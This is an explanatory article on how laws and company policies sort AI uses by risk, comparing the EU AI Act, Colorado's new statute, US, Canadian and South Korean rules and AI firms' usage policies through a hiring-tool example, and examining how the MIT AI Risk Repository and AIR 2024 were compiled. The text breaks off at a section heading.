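# How AI uses are sorted by risk, and where the categories fail

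## What does it mean to sort AI uses by risk?

Sorting AI uses by risk means grouping them by the harm they might cause and attaching duties to each group. Governments do this in laws and directives, and companies do it in policies that tell customers what they may build. A spam filter and a program that ranks job applicants can run on much the same software. But rule-makers ask far more of the people who build and run the ranking program, because its mistakes can keep someone from getting a job, while a mistake by the filter wastes a minute of someone's time.

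A risk taxonomy is an ordered set of such categories. A tier is a category that carries a fixed set of duties. A category's boundary is the rule or wording that determines whether a case falls inside it. A use is an AI system put to a stated purpose in a stated setting, such as ranking job applicants for an employer. One system can have many uses. A manager might use the same chatbot to draft a birthday speech and to screen CVs, and only the screening is likely to concern a regulator.

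Risk-based rules now dominate AI regulation worldwide, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper that proposes a statistical way to certify AI systems. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law amended in July 2026. The Act bans some practices, sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, requires openness about certain other systems and leaves the rest alone. The European Commission's introductory *AI Act* page lists these as four levels of risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) identifies only three, because legal scholars have argued that the openness duties do not form a separate level.

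### Uses, harms and models

People who talk about "AI risk categories" may be sorting any of three different things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Sorting AI uses by risk means looking at what a system is for and where it runs. The European Commission's examples of high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and exam marking.

Sorting harms means grouping the things that can go wrong, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes what is probably the largest collection of this kind, with 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. It classifies risks by their causes and, separately, by their effects, which fall into seven areas. A list of harms can't be converted into a list of uses, because one use can cause several harms and the same harm can come from many uses. A hiring tool can discriminate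 against applicants and also leak their data, while discrimination occurs in lending and policing as readily as in hiring. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and abuses, groups 219 incidents under "Discrimination and Toxicity", but that count alone doesn't show how many involved an employer.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no single use to classify, so the EU's AI Act does not sort them by purpose. Under Article 51, as the European Commission publishes it, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating point operations (elementary calculations on a computer). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026,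 says that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

There is a long-running debate over whether AI rules should apply to uses or to models. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), supporters of use-based rules want developers to be free to experiment, while supporters of model-based rules want to limit the paperwork to a few developers so that everyone else can use AI as they like. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject both approaches. They argue that use-based rules slow adoption by raising costs for AI companies' customers, and that model-based rules rely on computing power, which is only a rough proxy for danger. For example, a Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI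 released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the large companies at the frontier. Their proposal addresses dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks and expressly sets aside narrower systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces. Use categories matter most for these narrower systems, so the debate leaves the question of how to sort uses mostly unchanged.

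### What follows from a category

Under the AI Act, a system's risk tier determines its provider's legal obligations. Article 6 puts two groups of systems in the high-risk tier. The first is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which Annex I of the Act lists. The second is AI used in sensitive areas such as employment, education and policing, which Annex III lists. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) must pass a conformity assessment, arrange for human oversight and keep extensive technical documentation. A provider whose product is in the bottom tier has none of these obligations, though the Act encourages it to follow voluntary codes.

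Most of these duties do not yet apply. The bans have applied in stages since February 2025, but the rules for Annex III uses start on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late.

Regulators enforce the duties attached to an AI system's risk tier, so the tier determines what they check. The AI Office, a body inside the European Commission, supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, among others. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, sets out these powers. National authorities supervise most other systems.

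According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the EU database of AI systems, providers must register a high-risk system from Annex III in the database before putting it on the market. A public authority that deploys the system must also register, but a private employer need not. Anyone can view the entries, except those for certain security-relevant areas, which the Commission's *Article 49* page lists as law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

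Article 6(3) contains an exit rule, which lets a provider treat a system on a risky list as outside the tier if the provider concludes that it poses no significant risk. The provider must still write down the assessment and register the system. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form for such cases but kept the duty to register, which its drafters considered "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

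### What an ideal classification would look like

People classified things long before there was any AI to regulate, and the standard account of how they do it comes from sociology. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, studied the international list of diseases, race categories under apartheid and the coding of nurses' work. They describe a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things in order to get some kind of work done. An ideal one, in their account, would meet three demands:

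- One consistent principle governs the sorting. A family tree sorts people by descent and by nothing else, and a pile of letters in order of arrival uses only the date.
- The classes are mutually exclusive. Every case fits one box and only one. Website tabs have the same logic, as the textbook chapter *Understanding Classification* points out, since a visitor opens one tab at a time.
- Coverage is complete. Every case in the territory has a box, so a botanist who finds an unknown plant names it and does not simply walk past.

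Bowker and Star had never found a working system that met all of these requirements, and they doubted that one could exist. Their everyday example is a library that follows the Library of Congress scheme, which shelves books by subject. The library keeps rental bestsellers on a separate shelf, and the librarian locks up rare, expensive or pornographic books. Nobody has formally reclassified these books, but their places now depend on demand, price or decency, so the library sorts by several principles at once.

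A history of chemistry belongs with both history and chemistry, so the librarian has to choose one, and a colleague might have chosen the other. A donated box of unlabelled photographs belongs in no section, so it ends up behind the desk.

These departures from the ideal have causes other than carelessness. People disagree about what the principle is, misunderstand it, or find that a second principle helps them do their job. They feel torn over a case that has two sides. They sometimes leave a thing out because including it would be too expensive or cause political trouble. The international disease classification mixes at least four principles, and doctors and statisticians all over the world still use it. So a scheme for AI can fall short of the ideal and still be worth having. The EU's high-risk tier falls short because one of its routes follows existing product law and the other follows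 a list of sensitive areas. Misclassification matters more here than in a library, though. A book on the wrong shelf wastes a reader's afternoon, whereas a hiring tool in the wrong tier escapes every check described above, or a harmless tool has to go through all of them.

### Words for the parts of a scheme

A **hierarchy** is a scheme that gives each case one place in a tree of classes and subclasses. In the EU's list, employment is a class, and software that sorts CVs is a subclass of it.

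A **facet** is one independent aspect of a case, such as its sector or the people it affects, which the sorter records separately from the others. Slattery's scheme for causes records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether they did so on purpose, and whether this happened before or after the system went into service. With two answers to each question, the scheme covers eight combinations without listing them.

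A **residual category** holds whatever the named categories leave out. Bowker and Star counted seven on one of their own computer desktops, including "misc." and "remember to look up". Minimal risk in the AI Act is also residual, as Gasiola and colleagues note, because it covers every system that the other levels do not. A use may therefore be classed as minimal risk because someone examined it and found it harmless, or because nobody thought of it.

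A **boundary object** is something that several communities share but interpret differently. They agree on a loose definition, which each community makes more precise for its own use. The boundary is between the communities, not between categories. "High-risk" could be a boundary object if lawyers take it to mean a set of obligations and engineers take it to mean a set of tests to pass. Communities that keep separate schemes may instead use a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one scheme to those of another.

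**Coding** means assigning cases to categories. The coder can be a person or an automatic process, such as the one that supplies the AI Incident Database's harm categories. Agreement is how often coders give the same case the same category, either as a raw share or after correcting for matches expected by chance.

### How a boundary fails

Some AI uses don't fit any existing category. The AI Act's original eight bans did not name apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. After such apps spread, legislators added a ninth ban in 2026, which took effect on 2 December that year.

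An AI system can also fit two categories at once, if it is part of a regulated product and performs a use on the Annex III list. Each category has its own assessment procedure, and the 2026 amendment requires the provider to follow the one for the product.

Competent, careful people may classify the same AI incident differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a survey of how people record AI failures, attributes this to categories that overlap and serve different analytical purposes.

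The person who assigns the tier may also have an interest in the result, because higher tiers carry more duties. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company adjusts whatever the regulator measures to get a lower tier. Bowker and Star describe a similar problem in the nineteenth century, when ships that had called at ports on the way back from Mecca had to sit out a costly quarantine before they received a clean bill of health. A black market in clean bills soon appeared.

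Counts can change when categories change, even if the things being counted stay the same. Mortality tables for Britain in 1650 record 31 deaths by wolf, but by 1948 the international list of causes of death had no entry for wolves, so a later death would have been counted under a broader class of animals. Likewise, the two main public databases of AI incidents define "incident" slightly differently, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns readers to check how each is built before using it for counts. EU legislators also narrowed the term "safety component" in the 2026 amendment, and the tier for regulated products partly depends on that term. A component now qualifies only if preventing or reducing a danger to health, safety or property is part of its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and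 technical documents. Some components that might have counted as high-risk under the old wording no longer do, although the components themselves have not changed.

Finally, two communities may read the same word differently, and here that word is often "risk" itself. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which an engineer will read as something to calculate. But these harms include harms to fundamental rights, such as human dignity or a fair trial, and some legal scholars hold that putting a number on a right makes no sense. Gasiola and colleagues think the two readings are compatible if severity comes first in the weighing. They also found no method for calculating risk in any official document, from the impact assessment that accompanied the Commission's proposal in 2021 to its guidelines of 2025.

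## How do the main laws and company policies sort the same use?

Two versions of a hiring tool show how much the schemes differ. The first, the ranker, compares each application for a vacancy with the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list of candidates. The second, the copier, only copies dates and qualifications from the same applications into a table, without scoring the candidates.

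The EU's AI Act, a Colorado statute and South Korea's AI Basic Act apply to private companies. An American government directive and a Canadian one bind only federal departments. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies bind their customers.

### The EU's AI Act

A provider can work through the Act from the strictest rules down, starting with Article 5, which bans certain conduct. An ordinary ranker does nothing on that list, but a small addition could change this. The current text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans using AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans using biometric data to deduce a person's religion or trade union membership. So an interview tool that marked candidates down for looking nervous could be banned.

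Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a pacemaker, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. The 2026 amendment added that software used only for purposes such as convenience or quality control isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. The ranker is neither a regulated product nor a safety component of one, so Article 6(1) doesn't make it high-risk.

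Annex III of the EU AI Act lists specific high-risk use cases under eight areas. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, so a tool that works in one of these areas is not automatically high-risk. Under employment, point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertisements, the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates.

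The European Commission published these guidelines for comment on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in the Act, and planned to release the final text at the end of the year. Their examples are therefore provisional, but they are still the most detailed official account of where the boundary lies.

One of the Commission's examples is almost identical to the ranker. It compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, "top 5 candidates" lists or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". The Commission classes it as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its output is a primary input to the decision and could push down candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities. Adding a human reviewer doesn't lower the tier, since it doesn't change what the tool is for and the tier already requires human oversight. The exit rule in Article 6(3) doesn't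 apply either, because it excludes any system that evaluates people's personal characteristics, which the Act calls profiling.

The copier can use the exit rule. The Commission's draft examples of exempt systems include software that picks out information in CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search. The Commission calls this a "narrow procedural task", the ground in point (a) of the rule, but cites point (d), which covers preparatory tasks. A few pages earlier, it suggests that software that merely displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the use case. Under the current draft, the copier could plausibly be either exempt or outside the use case, and its provider would have duties to document and register only if it is exempt.

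The copier would also lose the exemption if its table fed the ranker, because the Commission would treat the two as a single high-risk system. A vendor therefore can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting its product into modules. A version that marked some CVs as "useful" and others as "less useful" would lose the exemption too, because that is a value judgement.

Two more pairs in the draft show how little it takes to cross the line:

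- Software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt. If it works out the necessary qualifications itself, it is high-risk.
- An employment agency's software that ranks candidates for a vacancy is high-risk. Software that ranks vacancies for a candidate, and shows the results only to that candidate, is outside the use case.

The second pair may involve much the same matching method. The difference is who controls the tool and who sees the output.

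The transparency duties in Article 50 can apply in addition to the high-risk ones. They took effect on 2 August 2026, two weeks after the Commission issued guidelines to help companies comply (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). A ranker that interviewed applicants through a chatbot would also have to meet these duties, but one that only processed CVs, without interacting with applicants, probably would not.

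The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties dates from 8 July 2026 and, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, three days after its publication. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published. A ranker on sale in Paris today already meets the definition of a high-risk system, but its provider has until 2 December 2027 to comply with the high-risk duties.

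### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that, like the EU's, regulated "high-risk" AI systems, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, that drops the high-risk category. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the bill passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1.

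Colorado's replacement AI law is due to start on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date on 20 November. California's rules on automated decisions, which apply to businesses that the state's privacy law covers, start the same day.

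The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) either covers a tool or doesn't, with no tiers. It covers tools that process personal data and materially influence a "consequential decision" about someone in one of seven domains: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. To "materially influence" a decision, a tool's output must be more than a trivial factor in it and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

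The ranker meets this test if the recruiter relies on its list. The employer must then tell applicants that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The developer must give the employer documentation on the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. The EU's rules will require an assessment before the ranker goes on sale, but this law does not.

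Colorado's law excludes the copier in several ways. Its definition of the technology excludes tools that a person uses solely to organise or present information for human review. Its definition of a consequential decision excludes the same activity, and also excludes narrow procedural tasks. Oddly, the separate exclusion for spreadsheets applies only if they use no machine learning, whereas an organising tool can run on a large language model and still be excluded. Unlike the EU provider that relies on the exit rule, the Colorado developer doesn't need to register anything or write down why the copier is harmless.

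Hard cases depend on the meaning of "materially". For example, if the copier's table lists the longest-serving candidates first and a recruiter reads only the first screen, it is unclear whether the tool is organising information or ranking candidates. The state attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on notices and human review. An interim draft, issued on 6 October 2026, also contains a presumption about when a tool has material influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, to narrow the presumption to the standard in the statute.

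The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while employers adjust. Crenshaw reasonably replied that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions.

### The US and Canadian federal governments

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that sets management rules for the US government, issued memorandum M-25-21. It sorts federal agencies' own uses of AI into high-impact uses and all others. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, binding or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum also lists purposes, including hiring for federal jobs, that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Agencies do the sorting themselves and can decide that a listed use doesn't meet the definition. High-impact uses need testing before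 launch, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and a way for people to appeal.

A ranker that a federal agency uses to fill jobs is presumed to be high-impact. If the agency's staff read every application in full, it might argue that the ranking isn't a "principal basis" for the decision, but that argument wouldn't work for an EU provider. The copier is unlikely to be the principal basis for a hiring decision.

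Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making also applies only inside the federal government. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, including, since a 2023 revision, decisions on internal matters such as hiring. A department that wants to use a system answers a questionnaire, and the score assigns the system to one of four impact levels. The ranker's level therefore depends on the department's answers, not on a fixed list. At the top two levels, a human has to make the final decision. The copier may be outside the directive altogether, because copying a date does little to assist anyone's judgement. If a department did score it, it would probably get the lowest level.

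### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It classes AI as high-impact if someone uses it in one of ten named areas, such as nuclear power, medical devices and hiring, and it may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The government can add areas by decree. The act has no banned tier.

Companies decide whether their own systems are high-impact and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the result. If a system is high-impact, the company must manage its risks, be able to explain its results, keep a human in charge and tell users in advance. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

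The ranker is probably high-impact, because hiring is on the list and a low rank can cost someone a job. The copier is also used in hiring but probably doesn't meet the effects test. The result is roughly the same as under the EU's exit rule, which uses four specific grounds instead of one general question.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies

Companies that sell access to AI models also sort uses, and a customer that breaks their rules can lose its account. OpenAI's usage policies, in the October 2025 version, work mainly by banning conduct. One ban covers automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. A customer may therefore build the copier, and may build the ranker if a person reviews the results, but may not let the ranker reject applicants on its own.

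Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in September 2025, has a category between banned and allowed called "high-risk use cases", which includes hiring tools and CV screening. Customers who build these tools must have a qualified person review the output and disclose that they use AI. Anthropic said these requirements apply when the output reaches consumers, not in dealings between businesses. It isn't obvious whether they cover a tool that an employer uses internally to rank applicants, since only the recruiter sees the ranking but it affects the applicant.

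Colorado's law gives such policies a legal role. A general chatbot falls outside the law if nobody markets or sets it up for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in them. A policy that allows the ranker as long as a human checks it may not be enough, because it doesn't prohibit that use. An AI company that wants to be sure of the exclusion might have to prohibit any use of its chatbot in hiring decisions.

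### The schemes side by side

| Scheme and status | What it sorts, and by what principle | Tiers | Who sorts | What is left over | Ranker | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; bans since 2025, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | AI systems, by banned conduct, product law and a list of uses in eight areas | Four on the Commission's count | Provider, before sale | Minimal risk, with no duties | High-risk | Exempt after a written assessment and registration, or outside the use case |
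| Colorado SB 26-189; from 1 January 2027 | Automated tools, by influence on decisions in seven domains | None; covered or not | Developer and employer | Tools without material influence, plus named exclusions | Covered | Not covered |
| US memorandum M-25-21; issued April 2025 | Federal agencies' uses, by effect on rights or safety, with a list of presumed cases | Two | The agency | All other agency uses | High-impact in a federal agency | Probably not high-impact |
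| Canada's directive; covers hiring since 2023 | Federal decision systems, by questionnaire score | Four levels | The department | Tools with no part in a decision | Level depends on the score | Outside, or lowest level |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act; in force since 22 January 2026 | AI in ten areas, by effect on life, safety or rights | High-impact or not | The company, which can ask the ministry | AI outside the areas or without significant effect | Probably high-impact | Probably not high-impact |
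| OpenAI's usage policies; October 2025 version | Customers' conduct, by a list of bans | Allowed or banned | The customer, with OpenAI enforcing | Whatever no ban covers | Allowed with human review, otherwise banned | Allowed |
| Anthropic's usage policy; September 2025 version | Customers' conduct, by a list of bans and a list of sensitive uses | Banned, high-risk, allowed | The customer, with Anthropic enforcing | Whatever neither list covers | High-risk if the output counts as reaching consumers | Allowed |

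The schemes sort the example more similarly than their wording suggests. All of them can cover hiring, and all exempt the copier, or nearly do. They use different phrases for much the same idea, that a tool matters when its output can change what happens to a person. The phrase is "materially influencing the outcome" in the EU's scheme, "materially influence" in Colorado's, and "principal basis" in the American memorandum. In each scheme, the party that builds or uses the tool makes the first judgement about its category.

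They also all leave some uses with few or no duties, and some leave far more than others. The two government directives put few or no duties on any private employer in the country.

### Where the same use changes tier

Suppose a firm in Denver sells the same ranker to a hospital in Ohio, a hospital in Colorado, a bakery chain in Lyon, a bank in Seoul and a ministry in Ottawa. In Ohio none of the five public schemes applies, although ordinary discrimination law still does. The tool is covered in Colorado, high-risk in Lyon and probably high-impact in Seoul. In Ottawa its level depends on a form the ministry has yet to fill in. The firm can't avoid the EU's rules by running the software from Denver, because the Act covers providers anywhere if someone in the Union uses the output.

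The schemes disagree most sharply about human review. OpenAI's policy allows an otherwise banned ranker if it has a human reviewer. Under the American memorandum, a thorough reviewer might take the ranker out of the high-impact group. In Colorado, the effect of review depends on whether the ranking still influences the result. In the EU, review does not change the ranker's classification.

I think the EU has the stronger argument on tools like the ranker, because a recruiter with 400 applications and a list of the "top 5" will mostly look at those five, whatever the procedure requires.

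The argument for letting review change the tier is that otherwise an employer whose staff read every file carries the same burden as one whose staff don't.

The schemes are also based on different evidence. EU classification depends on the purpose the provider states before sale, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Colorado's definition depends on what the tool actually does in a decision, so if an employer there starts ranking applicants with a general-purpose tool, the tool is covered from then on, even if its maker never intended it for hiring.

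Even the employment category covers different uses in the EU and Colorado. The Commission's draft classifies a platform that ranks self-employed tradespeople for customers as high-risk, because the ranking determines who gets work. Colorado's employment domain covers only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, so it would probably exclude the same platform. Software that picks which social media users see a job advertisement is high-risk in the EU if it profiles them, while Colorado excludes advertising from its consequential decisions.

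Outside hiring, Colorado's law and the EU's each list uses that the other doesn't. Colorado covers decisions about renting or buying a home and about insurance in general. The EU's list of essential private services includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not car insurance or a private landlord's choice of tenant, unless the landlord's software scores the tenant's credit. The EU also lists police and border-control uses in detail, but Colorado's seven domains name neither.

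The duties also start at different times. If neither date is delayed, an employer in Denver will have to give rejected applicants an explanation from January 2027, while an employer in Lyon using the same ranking tool will have no high-risk duties under the AI Act until December 2027.

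## Where do the lists of risky uses and harms come from?

Colorado's law covers decisions about insurance in general, while the EU's list of high-risk uses covers only life and health insurance. The two differ because legislators negotiate their lists. Researchers usually make theirs by merging earlier lists, or by reading reports of AI systems that went wrong and grouping what they find.

### Negotiation: how insurance got onto Annex III

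An EU law starts as a proposal from the European Commission. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each prepare their own version, then all three negotiate a common text. For the AI Act, the Commission's proposal dates from 21 April 2021, the Council's version from 25 November 2022 and the Parliament's from 14 June 2023. Frankfurt University of Applied Sciences' *AI Act Synopsis* (2023) puts the three side by side and marks their differences in colour, so a reader can follow one item across versions.

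The Commission didn't originally propose to treat insurance as high-risk. According to Holistic AI's *The Evolution of Requirements for Insurtech Under the EU AI Act*, the 2021 proposal mentioned insurance only to require liability cover for the outside bodies that assess AI systems. Seven months later Slovenia, which chaired the Council at the time, circulated a compromise text that added AI "for insurance purposes" to the point on essential services in Annex III. It also added digital infrastructure and systems that control emissions and pollution to the point on critical infrastructure (Council of the EU, 2021).

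Only part of this survived in the agreed text, which the Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024 and the Council of the EU (2024) published with every change to the original proposal marked. The final list kept digital infrastructure but dropped emissions control. It also narrowed the insurance item to risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, according to KYE Protocol's *EU AI Act — Annex III High-Risk Insurance*.

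An item stays on a negotiated list if enough governments and members of parliament accept its wording. Evidence may sway them, but it isn't required. The Act's rules for later additions are stricter. Under Article 7, the Commission acting alone can add a use to Annex III only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It must also consider whether systems used this way have already caused harm.

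Bargaining resumed with the 2026 amendment, this time over regulated products. In April the Council of the EU (2026) reported that governments would not support largely exempting medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery from the high-risk rules. Its presidency offered the Parliament a five-part compromise instead.

### Synthesis: the MIT AI Risk Repository

Dozens of lists of AI harms already exist, and they don't all sort by the same thing. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes taxonomies that sort by the area of risk, by who or what caused it, and by who suffered the consequences. Anyone who merges these lists has to decide which to read, what to copy and how to arrange the result. The MIT AI Risk Repository, the collection of 1,725 risks described earlier, is the best-documented attempt to merge them.

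Slattery's team registered a plan in advance, then in April 2024 searched a large index of academic papers and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that proposed a classification of AI risks. They left out documents that dealt with a single sector, such as medicine, or a single kind of risk, such as bias.

The search and the follow-up of citations found 17,288 articles. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from their choices and moves the articles most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. Among other conditions, they would stop only once the last 50 articles had contained nothing relevant and four papers they already knew to be important had appeared. One of the four had not appeared because a fault in the software had put it several thousand places down the queue. After they switched to a different model, it came up within the first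 two articles. They excluded 9,343 articles without reading them and kept 43 documents.

Only 21 of those 43 documents came from the search. Citations led to 13 more, and experts suggested nine. The team has since added 31 of the 122 documents that people recommended, often through a public form or in reply to the team's requests. So 40 of the 74 documents are there because someone recommended them. This is probably a sensible way to keep up with a fast-moving field, but it makes the repository a less systematic sample than its first stage suggests.

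Five researchers extracted the risks by copying each category and subcategory in its original wording. Each worked alone, and no second person repeated the extraction. Nearly identical risks from different documents can therefore appear as separate entries, so the total of 1,725 is the number of times risks were listed, not the number of distinct risks.

The researchers then arranged their material using a "best fit" synthesis, which means picking the most suitable existing framework and trying to sort the material into it. Where something doesn't fit, they add, merge or reword categories, repeating this until everything relevant has a place.

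Slattery's team did this twice. For causes they began with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which sorts dangerous AI by whether it became dangerous before or after its release and whether the cause lay outside or inside the system. They revised it three times to get the three questions described earlier, about responsibility, intent and timing. Each question also has the answer "other", which the team chose for 21% of the sorted risks on the question of responsibility. For effects they began with a 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which covers six areas of risk from language models. The main risks that didn't fit were system failures, security weaknesses and poor governance. The team added a seventh area, for system safety and limitations, and divided the seven areas into 24 subdivisions.

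This method is quick, but Slattery's team acknowledge that the starting framework shapes how they see the risks. Six of the seven areas in a list meant for all AI come from a list about language models. The team also sorted each risk into a single area even where several applied, and nobody outside the team has tested whether they would sort the risks the same way.

The MIT AI Risk Repository has grown quickly. Its *Repository Update* (2025) gives about 770 categories from 43 documents for the first release in August 2024, and the current paper, from March 2026, has 1,725 from 74. The original documents supplied about 18 categories each and the later ones about 31, so much of the growth comes from longer lists. The average document covers only 8 of the taxonomy's 24 subdivisions, which is the strongest argument for merging the lists. Other researchers have since adopted the taxonomy. For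 example, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked with the repository's team to sort over 1,000 laws and policies by this taxonomy and several others (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

### Synthesis from rules: AIR 2024

Slattery's team relied mostly on academic research, while *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by a group from American universities and the company Virtue AI, relied on government and company policies. The group read eight government documents from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies, line by line. They did not use language models because they worried about made-up categories. When two policies prohibited much the same thing in different words, such as unlicensed medical advice, the group merged them. They ended up with 314 narrow categories, which they grouped into 45 broader ones, then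 16, then four. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety test for language models, uses the same four-level hierarchy.

Of the 314 categories, 132 come from combining two lists, and some of those combinations may not appear in any of the documents. For privacy, the group paired every kind of violation with every kind of sensitive data, which gave 72 categories. For discrimination, it paired every activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, which gave 60.

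The companies agreed on a few categories but differed on the details. Every policy mentioned harassment, criminal activity, violations of privacy and particular kinds of sensitive data, and all but one mentioned child sexual abuse material. The group found 11 forms of harassment, such as doxxing and intimidation, but no company named more than six. Only Stability AI's policy specified non-consensual nudity. Two years later the EU banned apps that make such images.

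The group counted seven of the 45 broader categories as shared by the EU, the United States and China, although its list of shared categories has ten entries, including automated decision-making and discrimination. Some other categories appeared in only one country or region. Only Chinese rules and the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, mentioned disrupting social order. Those two companies' policies covered over 90% of the categories in China's rules on generative AI. The EU documents covered 23 categories when the group included the explanatory preambles, but the AI Act set mandatory requirements for only seven.

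These findings date from June 2024. OpenAI has since replaced the policy that the group read, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the American document, an executive order of October 2023. That order was the only one of the documents that mentioned harm to workers' rights and job quality. Unless a newer document includes that category, a group repeating the exercise today might drop it, even though the harm itself has not changed.

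### Collection from incidents

A third way to build a list is to start from past incidents. Two of the documents added to the MIT repository in December 2025 do this. One, by Li and colleagues, groups 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI by the type of harm, how it happened and who suffered it. The other, by Stanley and Lettie of the research organisation MITRE, draws on 135 chatbot incidents and links each risk to possible remedies.

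A list like this contains no purely imaginary risks, but it depends on what gets reported. A faked video of a politician makes the news within hours, but a hiring tool that marks down older applicants may run for years before anyone notices, because each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection.

### What justifies a category?

Librarians call the evidence that justifies a category its warrant. In 1911 E. Wyndham Hulme, the librarian of the British Patent Office, argued that a subject deserves its own class only if books about it exist, a principle known as literary warrant. He was criticizing people who organized libraries around a philosopher's map of all knowledge and ended up with classes that contained no books. Later librarians added user warrant, which justifies a category by what readers look for.

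By this standard, the MIT repository and AIR 2024 rest on literary warrant, because they include a risk if enough documents mention it. A risk that few people have written about therefore looks minor. AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems themselves could be harmed, appears in 3% of the MIT documents, and risks from several AI systems interacting appear in 7%. Slattery's team treat these low figures as gaps to fill, not as evidence that the risks are small. Frequency is also weaker evidence than it looks, because authors copy each other. Several documents in the repository are related to Weidinger's taxonomy, so their agreement partly reflects a shared origin.

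A list based on user warrant would start from the people who have to use it. An employer wants to know whether a CV tool is covered, and a rejected applicant wants to know whether anybody had to check it. A heading such as "socioeconomic and environmental harm" won't help either of them much.

Someone making a list also needs to know when to stop. The best-known answer comes from Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), *A Method for Taxonomy Development and Its Application in Information Systems*. The developer first decides what the taxonomy is for, then uses that purpose to choose the basic characteristic that will guide the categories. They work in rounds, either grouping real cases to find categories or proposing categories and looking for cases that fit. They stop when they have examined all the cases or a representative sample, every category holds at least one case, and the latest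 round did not add, merge or split any categories. The taxonomy should also be concise, comprehensive, easy to extend and useful for explaining the cases, though the developer has to judge whether it meets these standards.

Slattery's team came close to this, since they kept revising until the categories were stable. Annex III had no such test, because negotiators stop when they agree. The rule that every category needs a case also works better for description than for law. A regulator may want to ban a practice that nobody has started yet, and an empty category then means that the ban is working or was never needed.

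### How the sources shape the list

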